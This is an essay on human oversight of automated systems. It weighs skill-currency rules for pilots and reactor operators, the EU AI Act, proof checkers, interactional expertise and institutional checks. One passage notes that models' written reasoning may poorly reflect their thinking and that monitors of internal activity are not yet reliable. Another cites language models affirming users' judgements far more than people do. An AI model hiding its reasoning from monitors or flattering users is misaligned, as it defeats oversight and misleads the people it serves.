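The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It covers training more fully than the civilian laws do. The armed services must train operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and periodically review that training.

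However, the services review only the training, and the training covers only the weapon. An officer could know the weapon's limits perfectly and still have lost the practised moral judgement that Wood and Rebera's proposal depends on. Individual services have their own qualification rules for crews, but the directive does not require officers to show at set intervals that they still have that judgement.

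No treaty on autonomous weapons exists to fill this gap. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The drafters can still decide whether to ask only that operators be trained or also that they keep practising the task.

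### A warning from the EU's own supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why several common assumptions about oversight are unsafe, including the assumption that "human operators are able to do the task". The paper states that it offers no legal interpretation, but adds that rules built on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations. Article 26 fits that description fairly well.

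The EDPS warning is mainly that an operator may not be in the right state of mind to take control at a given moment. Its example is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on a phone. This lapse of attention is not evidence that the driver had forgotten how to drive. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge on the "impossible task" of monitoring but does not take up her point about unused skills.

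Another of its cases shows how little formal authority can achieve. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the power to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. If an employer can undermine a power written into the rules, it can also undermine a competence requirement, because competence is harder to see.

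The EDPS wants operators to learn how the system works, study cases in which it failed and know how to respond to such failures. For specialised work such as radiology, they should also have expertise in the field. A person could meet all of these conditions once and never decide another case by hand. The paper does describe a regular use of seeded errors that could reveal any resulting loss of skill. In airport security, software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert, but the scores would also show whether a screener was getting worse. The paper's conclusion calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs, which none of the laws on automated decisions yet provides.

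### Counting practice in cockpits and control rooms

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set minimum amounts of practice decades ago. *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, bars US airlines from using a pilot who has not made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane in the past 90 days. Takeoffs and landings in a suitable flight simulator count. A pilot who falls short must make three more takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who examines other pilots. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest limit authorised for the airline. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first.

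Relief pilots, who fly part of a long journey while colleagues rest, get few landings, and some lose their landing currency as a result. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes regaining it in the simulator as a routine chore for them, and adds that many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

The airline rule works well against long absences. It does less for a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on, because it doesn't specify how much of each takeoff or landing the pilot must fly by hand. It doesn't even include the condition that the eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* sets for smaller commercial operators, which counts only takeoffs and landings that the captain made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

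The rule for US reactor operators is much more demanding. To stay active under the eCFR's *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses*, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every calendar quarter. Operators who miss that target must work 40 hours under direction in the post they will fill before they can resume, including a complete tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. A representative of the plant must then certify that the operator's qualifications are current and valid.

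Shifts alone would not maintain every skill, since an operator can spend many of them watching a plant that runs steadily. Section 55.59 of the same regulations in the eCFR covers the unused skills by requiring continuous retraining in cycles of at most two years. Operators also sit a written examination, and every year they must pass an operating test. The regulation lists 27 operations and emergencies to practise, as far as these apply to the operator's plant. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including starting up the reactor and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a differently designed training programme in place of this list, but operators must still pass the yearly test.

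Operators can use a simulator to practise any task they do not perform at the plant. The simulator must reproduce the plant's expected behaviour in conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". This requirement does not cover unknown faults, a limit of simulator training that Bainbridge pointed out.

Senior operators, who direct the work of others, get credit for an exercise if they direct it while somebody else handles the controls. Even this strict regime does not always require supervisors to do the work themselves, but they must be present and give directions as it happens, which is much more than approving a result afterwards.

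The plant also has to keep each person's examination papers, answers and test results until the licence comes up for renewal, so an inspector can look up how a particular operator did last year. Article 26 does not require deployers to keep such records on the people who oversee their AI systems.

The rules in these two industries show that a legislator can define recent practice precisely enough for an employer to follow and an inspector to check. Their existence doesn't prove that they work. Neither regulation includes a reason for setting the minimum at three landings or 56 hours, and how much practice to require is a separate question.

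### The flying that nobody counted

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alerted airlines to an increase in manual handling errors, which it had found by analysing flight data. The alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly from an undesired state. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when the workload was low. Airlines were free to ignore the alert because it was only a recommendation.

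Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined what the FAA knew about the results. Auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices responsible for them. They found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not established whether the alert had led to more manual flying. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. According to PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp*, two of the nine airlines actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, the opposite of the alert's recommendation.

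The auditors found a similar gap in monitoring, the part of a pilot's work that most resembles overseeing an AI system. Only 5 of the 19 initial simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned it. Although the FAA is a mature safety regulator with decades of accident reports to learn from, its inspectors told the auditors that, apart from listening for the call-outs pilots make to each other, they did not know how to judge whether a pilot was monitoring well.

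The minimum of three takeoffs and landings was in force throughout, but it could not reveal the problem, because a pilot can meet it and still hand over to the autopilot soon after takeoff. The Office of Inspector General notes that pilots may generally engage the autopilot from 500 feet, or lower if the FAA has approved it. The regulator was therefore counting landings when its concern was manual flying, whatever studies show about how much skill pilots have lost.

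The FAA has since made some manual flying compulsory in training, including recovery from a stall and flight without reliable airspeed readings. For everyday flights, it still only gives advice. Its 2017 alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, but advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. *Flightpath Management* (2022), which also covers manual flying, likewise offers guidance and recommended practices. The FAA drew up a survey for 324 operators to find out how airlines had responded to the 2017 alert. It would have had less need for the survey if it already had a count of how much pilots flew by hand.

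It is sensible to avoid quotas for manual flying on flights with passengers on board. The FAA wants the captain to weigh the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and the time of day before switching the autopilot off, and a pilot who is two hours short at the end of the month might choose a bad moment. This concern applies much less to a minimum number of simulator hours with the autopilot off, and less still to office work, where a caseworker can decide a claim by hand without putting anyone in danger.

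### Article 26 written like the reactor rule

The table applies the reactor rule to two workplaces, as if Article 26 had included it. One is a hospital that uses software to mark suspected bleeds on head scans, and the other is a benefits office that uses software to recommend whether to grant a claim. The table keeps the rule's own figures, though nothing suggests that they would be right for either workplace.

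| | Reactor operator | Radiologist | Benefits caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | The same hours spent reading scans before seeing the software's findings | The same hours spent deciding claims before seeing the recommendation |
| Return after a lapse | 40 hours under direction, with a plant tour and shift handovers | 40 hours alongside a radiologist in current practice, with handovers of the waiting scans | 40 hours alongside a caseworker in current practice, with a review of recent successful appeals |
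| Yearly test | Operating test | Stored scans with known diagnoses, first without the software and then with seeded errors in its findings | Old claims that a tribunal has settled, first without the software and then with seeded errors in its recommendations |
| Rare events | 27 operations and emergencies, every one or two years | A shift with the software down; unusual bleeds; poor images | A day with the software down; conflicting income records; unusual households |
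| Records | Examination papers and test results, kept until licence renewal | Test scores and number of scans read unaided | Test scores and number of claims decided unaided |

The rule's central sentence might read: "A deployer shall assign oversight only to a person who has worked at least 56 hours in the preceding quarter on cases of the same kind without seeing the system's output, and who has passed a test of unaided performance in the preceding year." An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. The test would also need a limit on the false-alarm rate.

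The reactor rule has no equivalent of the words "without sight of the system's output". It counts shifts spent performing "the functions of an operator". If the same rule were applied to a radiologist whose function is now to review the software's findings, it would count hours of reviewing. The radiologist could stay active for a whole career without reading any scan unaided, much as a pilot can meet the airline rule with very little manual flying. A minimum practice requirement protects only the activity it counts, so whoever writes it has to decide which skill to keep.

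Radiologists can practise without depriving patients of the software's benefit if they read the scan and record a finding before the software shows its result. The EDPS mentions this order of work in radiology as a way to reduce automation bias. However, it takes longer than reviewing the software's findings, so the hospital would save less time than it hoped.

A stored scan usually has a right answer, confirmed by a later scan or an operation. Many benefits claims also have a right answer, but some depend on the caseworker's discretion, and two experienced caseworkers may reasonably disagree about them. A yearly test for the benefits office could use only claims with a settled outcome, so it would leave out some of the cases in which a person's judgement matters most.

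Enforcement would also be harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each operator for a particular plant, and there are few plants. Article 26 will apply to every organisation in the EU that uses a high-risk system, including small firms, and the EU has just relaxed a much milder duty on AI literacy because of the burden on them. A minimum practice requirement is more plausible for hospitals, benefits offices and other large deployers that already keep records of who handled which case.

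A law that tests people directly may still need to require hours of practice, depending on how good the test is. A radiologist who passes every year without any unaided practice seems to have shown that the practice was unnecessary, but a test samples only a few dozen cases, people can prepare for it, and its writers can include only the kinds of error they know about. The reactor rule requires both shifts and tests, so it does not rely on either alone. It also requires applicants to pass a written examination and an operating test before they receive a licence. For AI, an entry test of that kind would matter most for people who trained with the software from the start, because a rule that only preserves old skills does nothing for people who never acquired them.

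## The case that people can judge work they no longer do

People can sometimes judge work that they cannot do themselves. A householder who has never laid a tile can see that a new roof leaks. The argument that oversight fails when practice stops assumes that overseers need skill in the task to catch the errors that matter. If that assumption is wrong, employers don't have to keep overseers in practice, and rules about shifts and landings preserve an unnecessary skill.

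### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5. The conjecture dated from 1939, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Stephen Smale put it on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century.

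The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the rule stretches space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, inputs close to that point all give different outputs, so one can undo the rule there. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole rule, and no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

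Alpöge's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z. With u standing for 1 + xy, it returns these three:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), since almost every term is zero. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), u and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so nobody can undo the rule. The determinant must also be the same everywhere. It is always −2, which a student can confirm with some calculus and lengthy algebra, or a computer in moments.

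The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Finding the rule was much harder. Its terms go up to degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients had to cancel to leave only −2, but each of the three formulas has just 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao judged it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a rule by brute force. A person can therefore check in an afternoon a result that specialists had failed to find in more than eighty years.

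The checker may still not understand why the rule works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They can explain which terms appear in the formulas but not the coefficients. Tao worked backwards to a fuller explanation, in which the rule comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). But Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one crucial step. These gaps in explanation would matter to an overseer who had to predict where the same method might go wrong next time, but not to somebody who only has to accept or reject the counterexample.

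### Long proofs and proof checkers

A counterexample is unusually easy to check because a single case is enough to disprove a conjecture. To show that no counterexample exists, a mathematician needs a proof that covers every possible rule, and such proofs can be long. Agol (2004), in *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, forwarded an announcement by Mel Hochster of the University of Michigan that another mathematician had proved the conjecture for two dimensions. Hochster had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." The proof was wrong. An editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, citing an email from Hochster, reported that it had a flaw, and Tao lists the two-dimensional case as still open. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* lists at least five other incorrect proofs that were published. Hochster was a specialist with ample time, so skill and effort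 don't guarantee a correct judgement either.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle take over most of this labour. Somebody first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. The author of the proof, human or AI, writes the steps in the same language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof. A reader who trusts that program can accept a proof without being able to write or even follow it, and without trusting its author. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked Alpöge's rule in Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

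A proof checker does not show that the theorem was stated correctly. The Jacobian conjecture is about number systems in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Suppose the person writing it in Lean forgets that condition. In the arithmetic of odd and even numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0, the rule x + x² has the derivative 1 + 2x, which always equals 1, but the rule turns both 0 and 1 into 0. Lean would accept this valid one-line disproof, but it would not settle the problem that mathematicians cared about. Ramos and colleagues closed a similar gap by having Isabelle prove that the entries in their formal Jacobian are correct for the rule.

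The overseer therefore has to read only the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page, instead of the proof. This saves a lot of reading, but the overseer still has to know the subject to spot the missing condition. It is an open question whether mathematicians would keep that knowledge if they stopped proving things themselves.

### Work with no quick check

Few occupations have anything like a proof checker, and much of their work involves the harder kind of claim. A radiologist can look at a bleed that software has marked, but has to search the whole scan to confirm that the software missed none. A caseworker can compare the income in a recommendation with a payslip, but has no figure to compare if the software has overlooked an allowance that the claimant never mentioned. Programmers can't test code for a requirement that nobody wrote down. Such omissions may well be the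 worst faults, and to find them the overseer needs a good idea of what complete work would contain.

Open-ended work is slow to check even when nothing is missing. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers that an AI model had graded, along with a sample solution. Participants had 20 minutes to find the grading errors, or less than 15 seconds an answer. They had no shortcut, so checking an answer more or less meant grading it again. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

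The argument about lost practice therefore fails for work that has a short, complete check. An overseer can judge such work without being able to produce it, as long as they can run the check and know that it is the right one. Diagnosis, benefits decisions and the choice of military targets mostly lack such a check.

### Judgement learned from practitioners

In those fields an overseer needs judgement, and the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that people can acquire it without doing the work. They can gain what Collins and Evans call *interactional expertise*, a command of a field's language, including much that practitioners never write down, by talking with practitioners over a long time. Interactional experts lack *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work, but Collins and Evans believe that their understanding can be as good as a practitioner's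 for making technical judgements.

The idea owes much to the years Harry Collins spent among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the necessary level and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", and it had not. The big detectors would need this arrangement to have enough light. Barish agreed that it could add noise, but considered this an engineering problem and no threat to the design.

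Collins was not a physicist but had noticed something that the prototype had not tested, which is the kind of thing overseers need to notice. But LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so an overseer who had stopped the project over this question would have rejected a sound plan. Collins did not ask for that power, and wrote in a book about the physicists that interactional expertise was "not a sufficient basis" for such judgements in nearly every case, chiefly because Barish had to act on the decision and answer for it. Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis independently, which led to another heated disagreement with the physicists. Collins and Evans now describe that attempt as futile.

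### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the game that inspired the Turing test. A member of a group questions two hidden people, a genuine member and a pretender, and tries to tell them apart. In Collins's account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour. Collins attributes this to a lifetime of hearing others talk about colour. In contrast, *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could identify pretenders who had not been immersed in a group's language.

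Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes a test in which Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field. The conditions favoured him because the organisers banned mathematical questions, edited the answers to remove giveaways of style, and had the judges concentrate on substance. Collins and Evans acknowledge this, and say they never defined interactional expertise as passing such a test.

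The colour-blind result also shows that the game reveals little about some kinds of oversight. A colour-blind person who talks perfectly about red and green still can't see that an electrician has swapped the red and green wires. Reading a scan also depends partly on perception. Interactional expertise seems better suited to judging plans, arguments and reports, where the possible errors are in the words.

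*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing whether people can spot a plausible fake. The researchers asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe crossing a road at traffic lights, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted specialists who train blind people to get about and had 13 years' experience on average, and 136 sighted people who rarely met anyone blind. The study's statistical model implies scores of roughly 0.9 for the blind judges, 0.7 for the specialists and 0.4 for the other sighted judges at telling real blind accounts from imitations, on a scale where zero means guessing.

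The specialists appear to have learned much, but not all, of what blind people know about crossing roads. But the genuine accounts averaged 338 words and the imitations 184, so any judge could have used length as a clue. Length alone would not explain why the specialists did better than other sighted people. Experiments that directly compare people who do a task with people who only watch it test the same idea more strictly.

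### Objections to interactional expertise

Collins and Evans also defend a bolder claim, the "strong interactional hypothesis", that somebody with the fullest interactional expertise would, in principle, be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. One early piece of evidence was Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth but completely fluent in speech. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, which gave her some physical basis for understanding the world. Collins replied that the interesting fact was how much she had learned with so little physical ability. Collins and Evans have since conceded that Sacks is not a reliable source on this point, and that the hypothesis needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development.

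Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people who were more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better, which looks like evidence that practice matters. Collins and Evans reply that these people also hear more of the talk that goes with the work, so the finding bears only weakly on their hypothesis that people can gain this understanding through talk alone. Their point is fair, but it doesn't show that the talk helped. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to test, because people who fail may have heard too little of the talk and those who pass may have had some practice.

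Other critics want a broader concept of interactional expertise. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy would extend it to anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with practitioners. *Interactional Expertise*, by the University of Waterloo research group CoLab, presents the concept as a way to recognise the relevant knowledge of people who would not otherwise pass for experts. Collins and Evans reply that a loose definition would admit people who only believe that they understand. They cite parents who became convinced, from their own children's symptoms and from press reports, that the MMR vaccine caused autism. These parents were deeply engaged with the subject but had no contact with the specialists who knew which papers to ignore. Mads Goddiksen would allow for expertise gained in the classroom, but Collins and Evans argue that courses do not teach science as researchers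 practise it. An overseer trained only with a manual and a week's course would not meet their standard.

Full immersion takes years, but the more serious obstacle to relying on it after automation is that it needs a community of people who still do the work. Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that an individual can learn a language without sharing its speakers' physical experience, but that the community's language depends on that experience. Collins and Evans suspect that an interactional expert's understanding would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. They also warn against relying on experts whose knowledge is out of date. Scientists with outdated knowledge contributed to the South African president Thabo Mbeki's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women.

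A hospital manager who has never read a scan could therefore learn a great deal from radiologists who read them every day. But if every radiologist in the hospital only reviews the software's findings, the manager has nobody left to learn from. Some overseers can rely on interactional expertise instead of practising, but only while others in the profession still practise.

### Supervision as a skill of its own

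Editors improve novels they could not have written, and coaches correct athletes who are far better than they ever were. Staff in a railway control room direct trains without driving them. Part of their skill is supervision itself, which includes knowing where mistakes tend to occur, which cases deserve a closer look, what is missing, and when to call for help. If this is a separate skill, an organisation could teach it directly and let overseers practise it every day, because automation removes the original work but creates more supervision.

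Researchers have begun to treat AI oversight this way. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany whose participants described oversight as a human activity that needs its own training and clear roles. They proposed measuring it partly by how many erroneous outputs overseers detect and override. Faas and colleagues likewise distinguish domain experts from "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures. The EU's AI Act seems to leave room for such a profession, since an overseer can be an outside contractor as well as an employee who uses the system.

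The grading workshops suggest what these experts might learn. Participants felt better about their work when they stopped checking everything and instead concentrated on borderline cases or used what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unjustly. Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the task, so this does not establish that participants caught more errors, and settling borderline cases also still requires the ability to grade.

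The familiar examples are also ambiguous, because many coaches used to play and many editors write, so their success may come partly from practice. Collins and Evans mention coaches who were never athletes, but are unsure how to classify managers of technical projects, who may be relying on experience of similar work elsewhere. An occupation in which nobody had ever done the underlying task would be a much better test, but few exist.

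Coaches also find out every week whether their advice worked. A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal may never hear of it if the claimant doesn't appeal, and years of supervision without that information could make the caseworker more confident without much improving their judgement. Planted errors, like those shown to airport screeners, would provide some of this feedback, but only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

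### Competence borrowed from tools

Overseers might also use AI tools to make up for the skills they lack. A second AI system might search the scan for bleeds that the first one missed and mark them. The radiologist could then examine the marked spots, which is easier than noticing an omission. Other tools might break a long piece of work into small claims, or set out the arguments for and against an answer, so that a person could judge work well beyond their own ability. Several research groups have tested this kind of AI-assisted judging in experiments.

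The weakness of this approach is that an AI checker may share the errors of the system it checks. Two programs that learned from similar scans may both miss the same unusual bleed, and a radiologist who can no longer read scans unaided would take their agreement as reassurance. The checker also needs evidence to work from. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, worries that a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to its thinking (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but in December 2026 it judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

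## The case that control should not rest on the individual overseer

Some critics think employers are pursuing the wrong goal if they try to keep overseers competent, whether by making them practise or by placing them among people who still do the work. One group argues that institutions should decide whether to use a system at all, before anyone starts overseeing it. Another argues that the best systems now outperform their overseers, so overriding them usually makes the result worse. If either group is right, it matters much less whether a radiologist or a caseworker stays in practice.

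### Oversight on paper

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, court rulings, guidelines and manuals. Of these, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies call for. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Discretion often makes decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Guidance on meaningful input calls for officials to understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations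 more.

The judges routinely rule on pretrial release, so lost practice is unlikely to explain what they did, and a minimum practice requirement would probably not have helped. Some of their overrides may have come from fear of blame if a released defendant committed a crime, rather than from misjudging the risk. Green mentions one contrary result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors of a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. Some overseers can evidently correct a tool's errors, but an agency can't assume that its own staff are among them.

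Green's larger complaint is that a promise of oversight makes a bad tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The software estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the software and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any. In Green's view, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough for judges to use at all.

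Some objections to a tool would remain even if people oversaw it perfectly. Police could use an accurate facial recognition system to watch an entire neighbourhood, with skilled officers checking every match. Green thinks good oversight would make such a system harder to oppose.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Oversight also affects who gets the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blame for a failure falls on the nearest operator, who had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology.

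One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979 and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", but it also described systemic problems at the plant. Managers had known for weeks about the blockages that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

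The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 may also have involved lost skill. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew had enough height and time to recover by lowering the nose. But two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish cites a suggestion that deskilling was a primary reason for their failure to recover. The aircraft's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot at the controls could feel the other's control inputs. At one point the angle of the wings was so extreme that the computer discarded the reading and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing, but this aircraft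 still had the old ones. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports focused on the pilots.

The Air France crash supports requiring practice at least as much as it supports holding institutions responsible, since a pilot with more experience of flying by hand might have saved the aircraft. Elish's argument concerns who should answer for that lack of experience. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, even though manufacturers, airlines and regulators have arranged the work so that the autopilot does most of the flying. Elish does not oppose automation, which has made air travel much safer.

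Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no radiation. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to the accidents becoming public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, described the more usual sequence in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. After two Boeing crashes, he said, people first blamed the pilots and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

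### Checks before and around the overseer

Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they use it, in a written report on whether the algorithm should play any part in the decision and what evidence shows that people can oversee it. If the decision follows clear rules, an agency could leave most of the work to a well-tested algorithm, and too much human involvement might even make decisions worse. Decisions that need discretion would stay with people unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them. The agency would run these experiments before adopting the tool, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would then publish the report and wait for the public or an elected body to approve the tool before using it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018.

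Such an experiment would show whether officials can oversee a tool when it is introduced. It could miss a gradual loss of that ability, because the staff who take part learned the work before the tool existed, like Bainbridge's first generation of operators. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities, but a record of overrides leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. To detect fading skill, an agency would have to repeat the experiment regularly, with deliberately planted errors.

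Laux agrees with Green about evidence and adds checks modelled on democratic government, in which elections, courts and divided powers protect citizens who have reason to distrust officials. Some overseers, such as doctors, can change a decision while it is still open, and others, such as auditors and appeal bodies, review it afterwards. Under Laux's scheme, auditors would rotate so that they do not depend on the companies that hire them. Groups would make some decisions, since one member's bias may cancel out another's, and people harmed by poor oversight could go to court. These checks can conflict, because an auditor who moves on too soon never gets to know the system. Laux also thinks two people, the number the AI Act requires to confirm a biometric match, are almost always too few for pooling their judgements to improve accuracy.

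Laux would also test whether instructions to overseers work. An employer can give someone two sheets of instructions about bias and record having done so, but has to test that person afterwards to find out whether the instructions had any effect. Laux admits that this testing is slow and costly.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the ability to oversee AI depends more on working relationships than on individual skill. Banks cites research on radiology, policing, financial trading and law in which professionals developed expertise through their dealings with one another. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan asks a colleague, and both may learn something. If the software's answer seems certain, the radiologist may not ask. Language models may also make professionals less tolerant of criticism. In one study Banks cites, leading models affirmed their users'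 judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Banks wants overseers to maintain their relationships with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect, even when those relationships involve conflict.

This is plausible, but Banks does not test whether departments that talk more also catch more errors. Like interactional expertise, the proposal is also limited by its need for colleagues who still do the work.

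Institutional checks move judgement to other people, who have to be good at it. Laux suggests that the auditor of a hospital's AI system may need advanced statistics but not a full medical education. Statistics would help the auditor find out whether the system makes more errors for some patients than for others. But the auditor also needs correct diagnoses to identify the errors, and where no later scan or operation has settled the matter, these have to come from doctors who can diagnose unaided. A small panel of radiologists who still read scans by themselves might be enough to test software that hundreds of hospitals use. The profession would then still need to preserve some unaided practice, though much less than if every radiologist had to keep the skill.

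### When overriding makes the result worse

The other group of critics starts from the overseer's accuracy. Suppose software answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, its overseer would answer 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 34 cases, and the software is right in 27 of these and the overseer in 7. An overseer who always insisted on their own answer would reduce correct decisions from 90 to 70. Overriding improves the total only if the software is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. An overseer who overrode the software in 3 of the 7 cases and 2 of the 27 would raise the total to 91. If they overrode it in 4 of the 27 instead of 2, the total would fall to 89.

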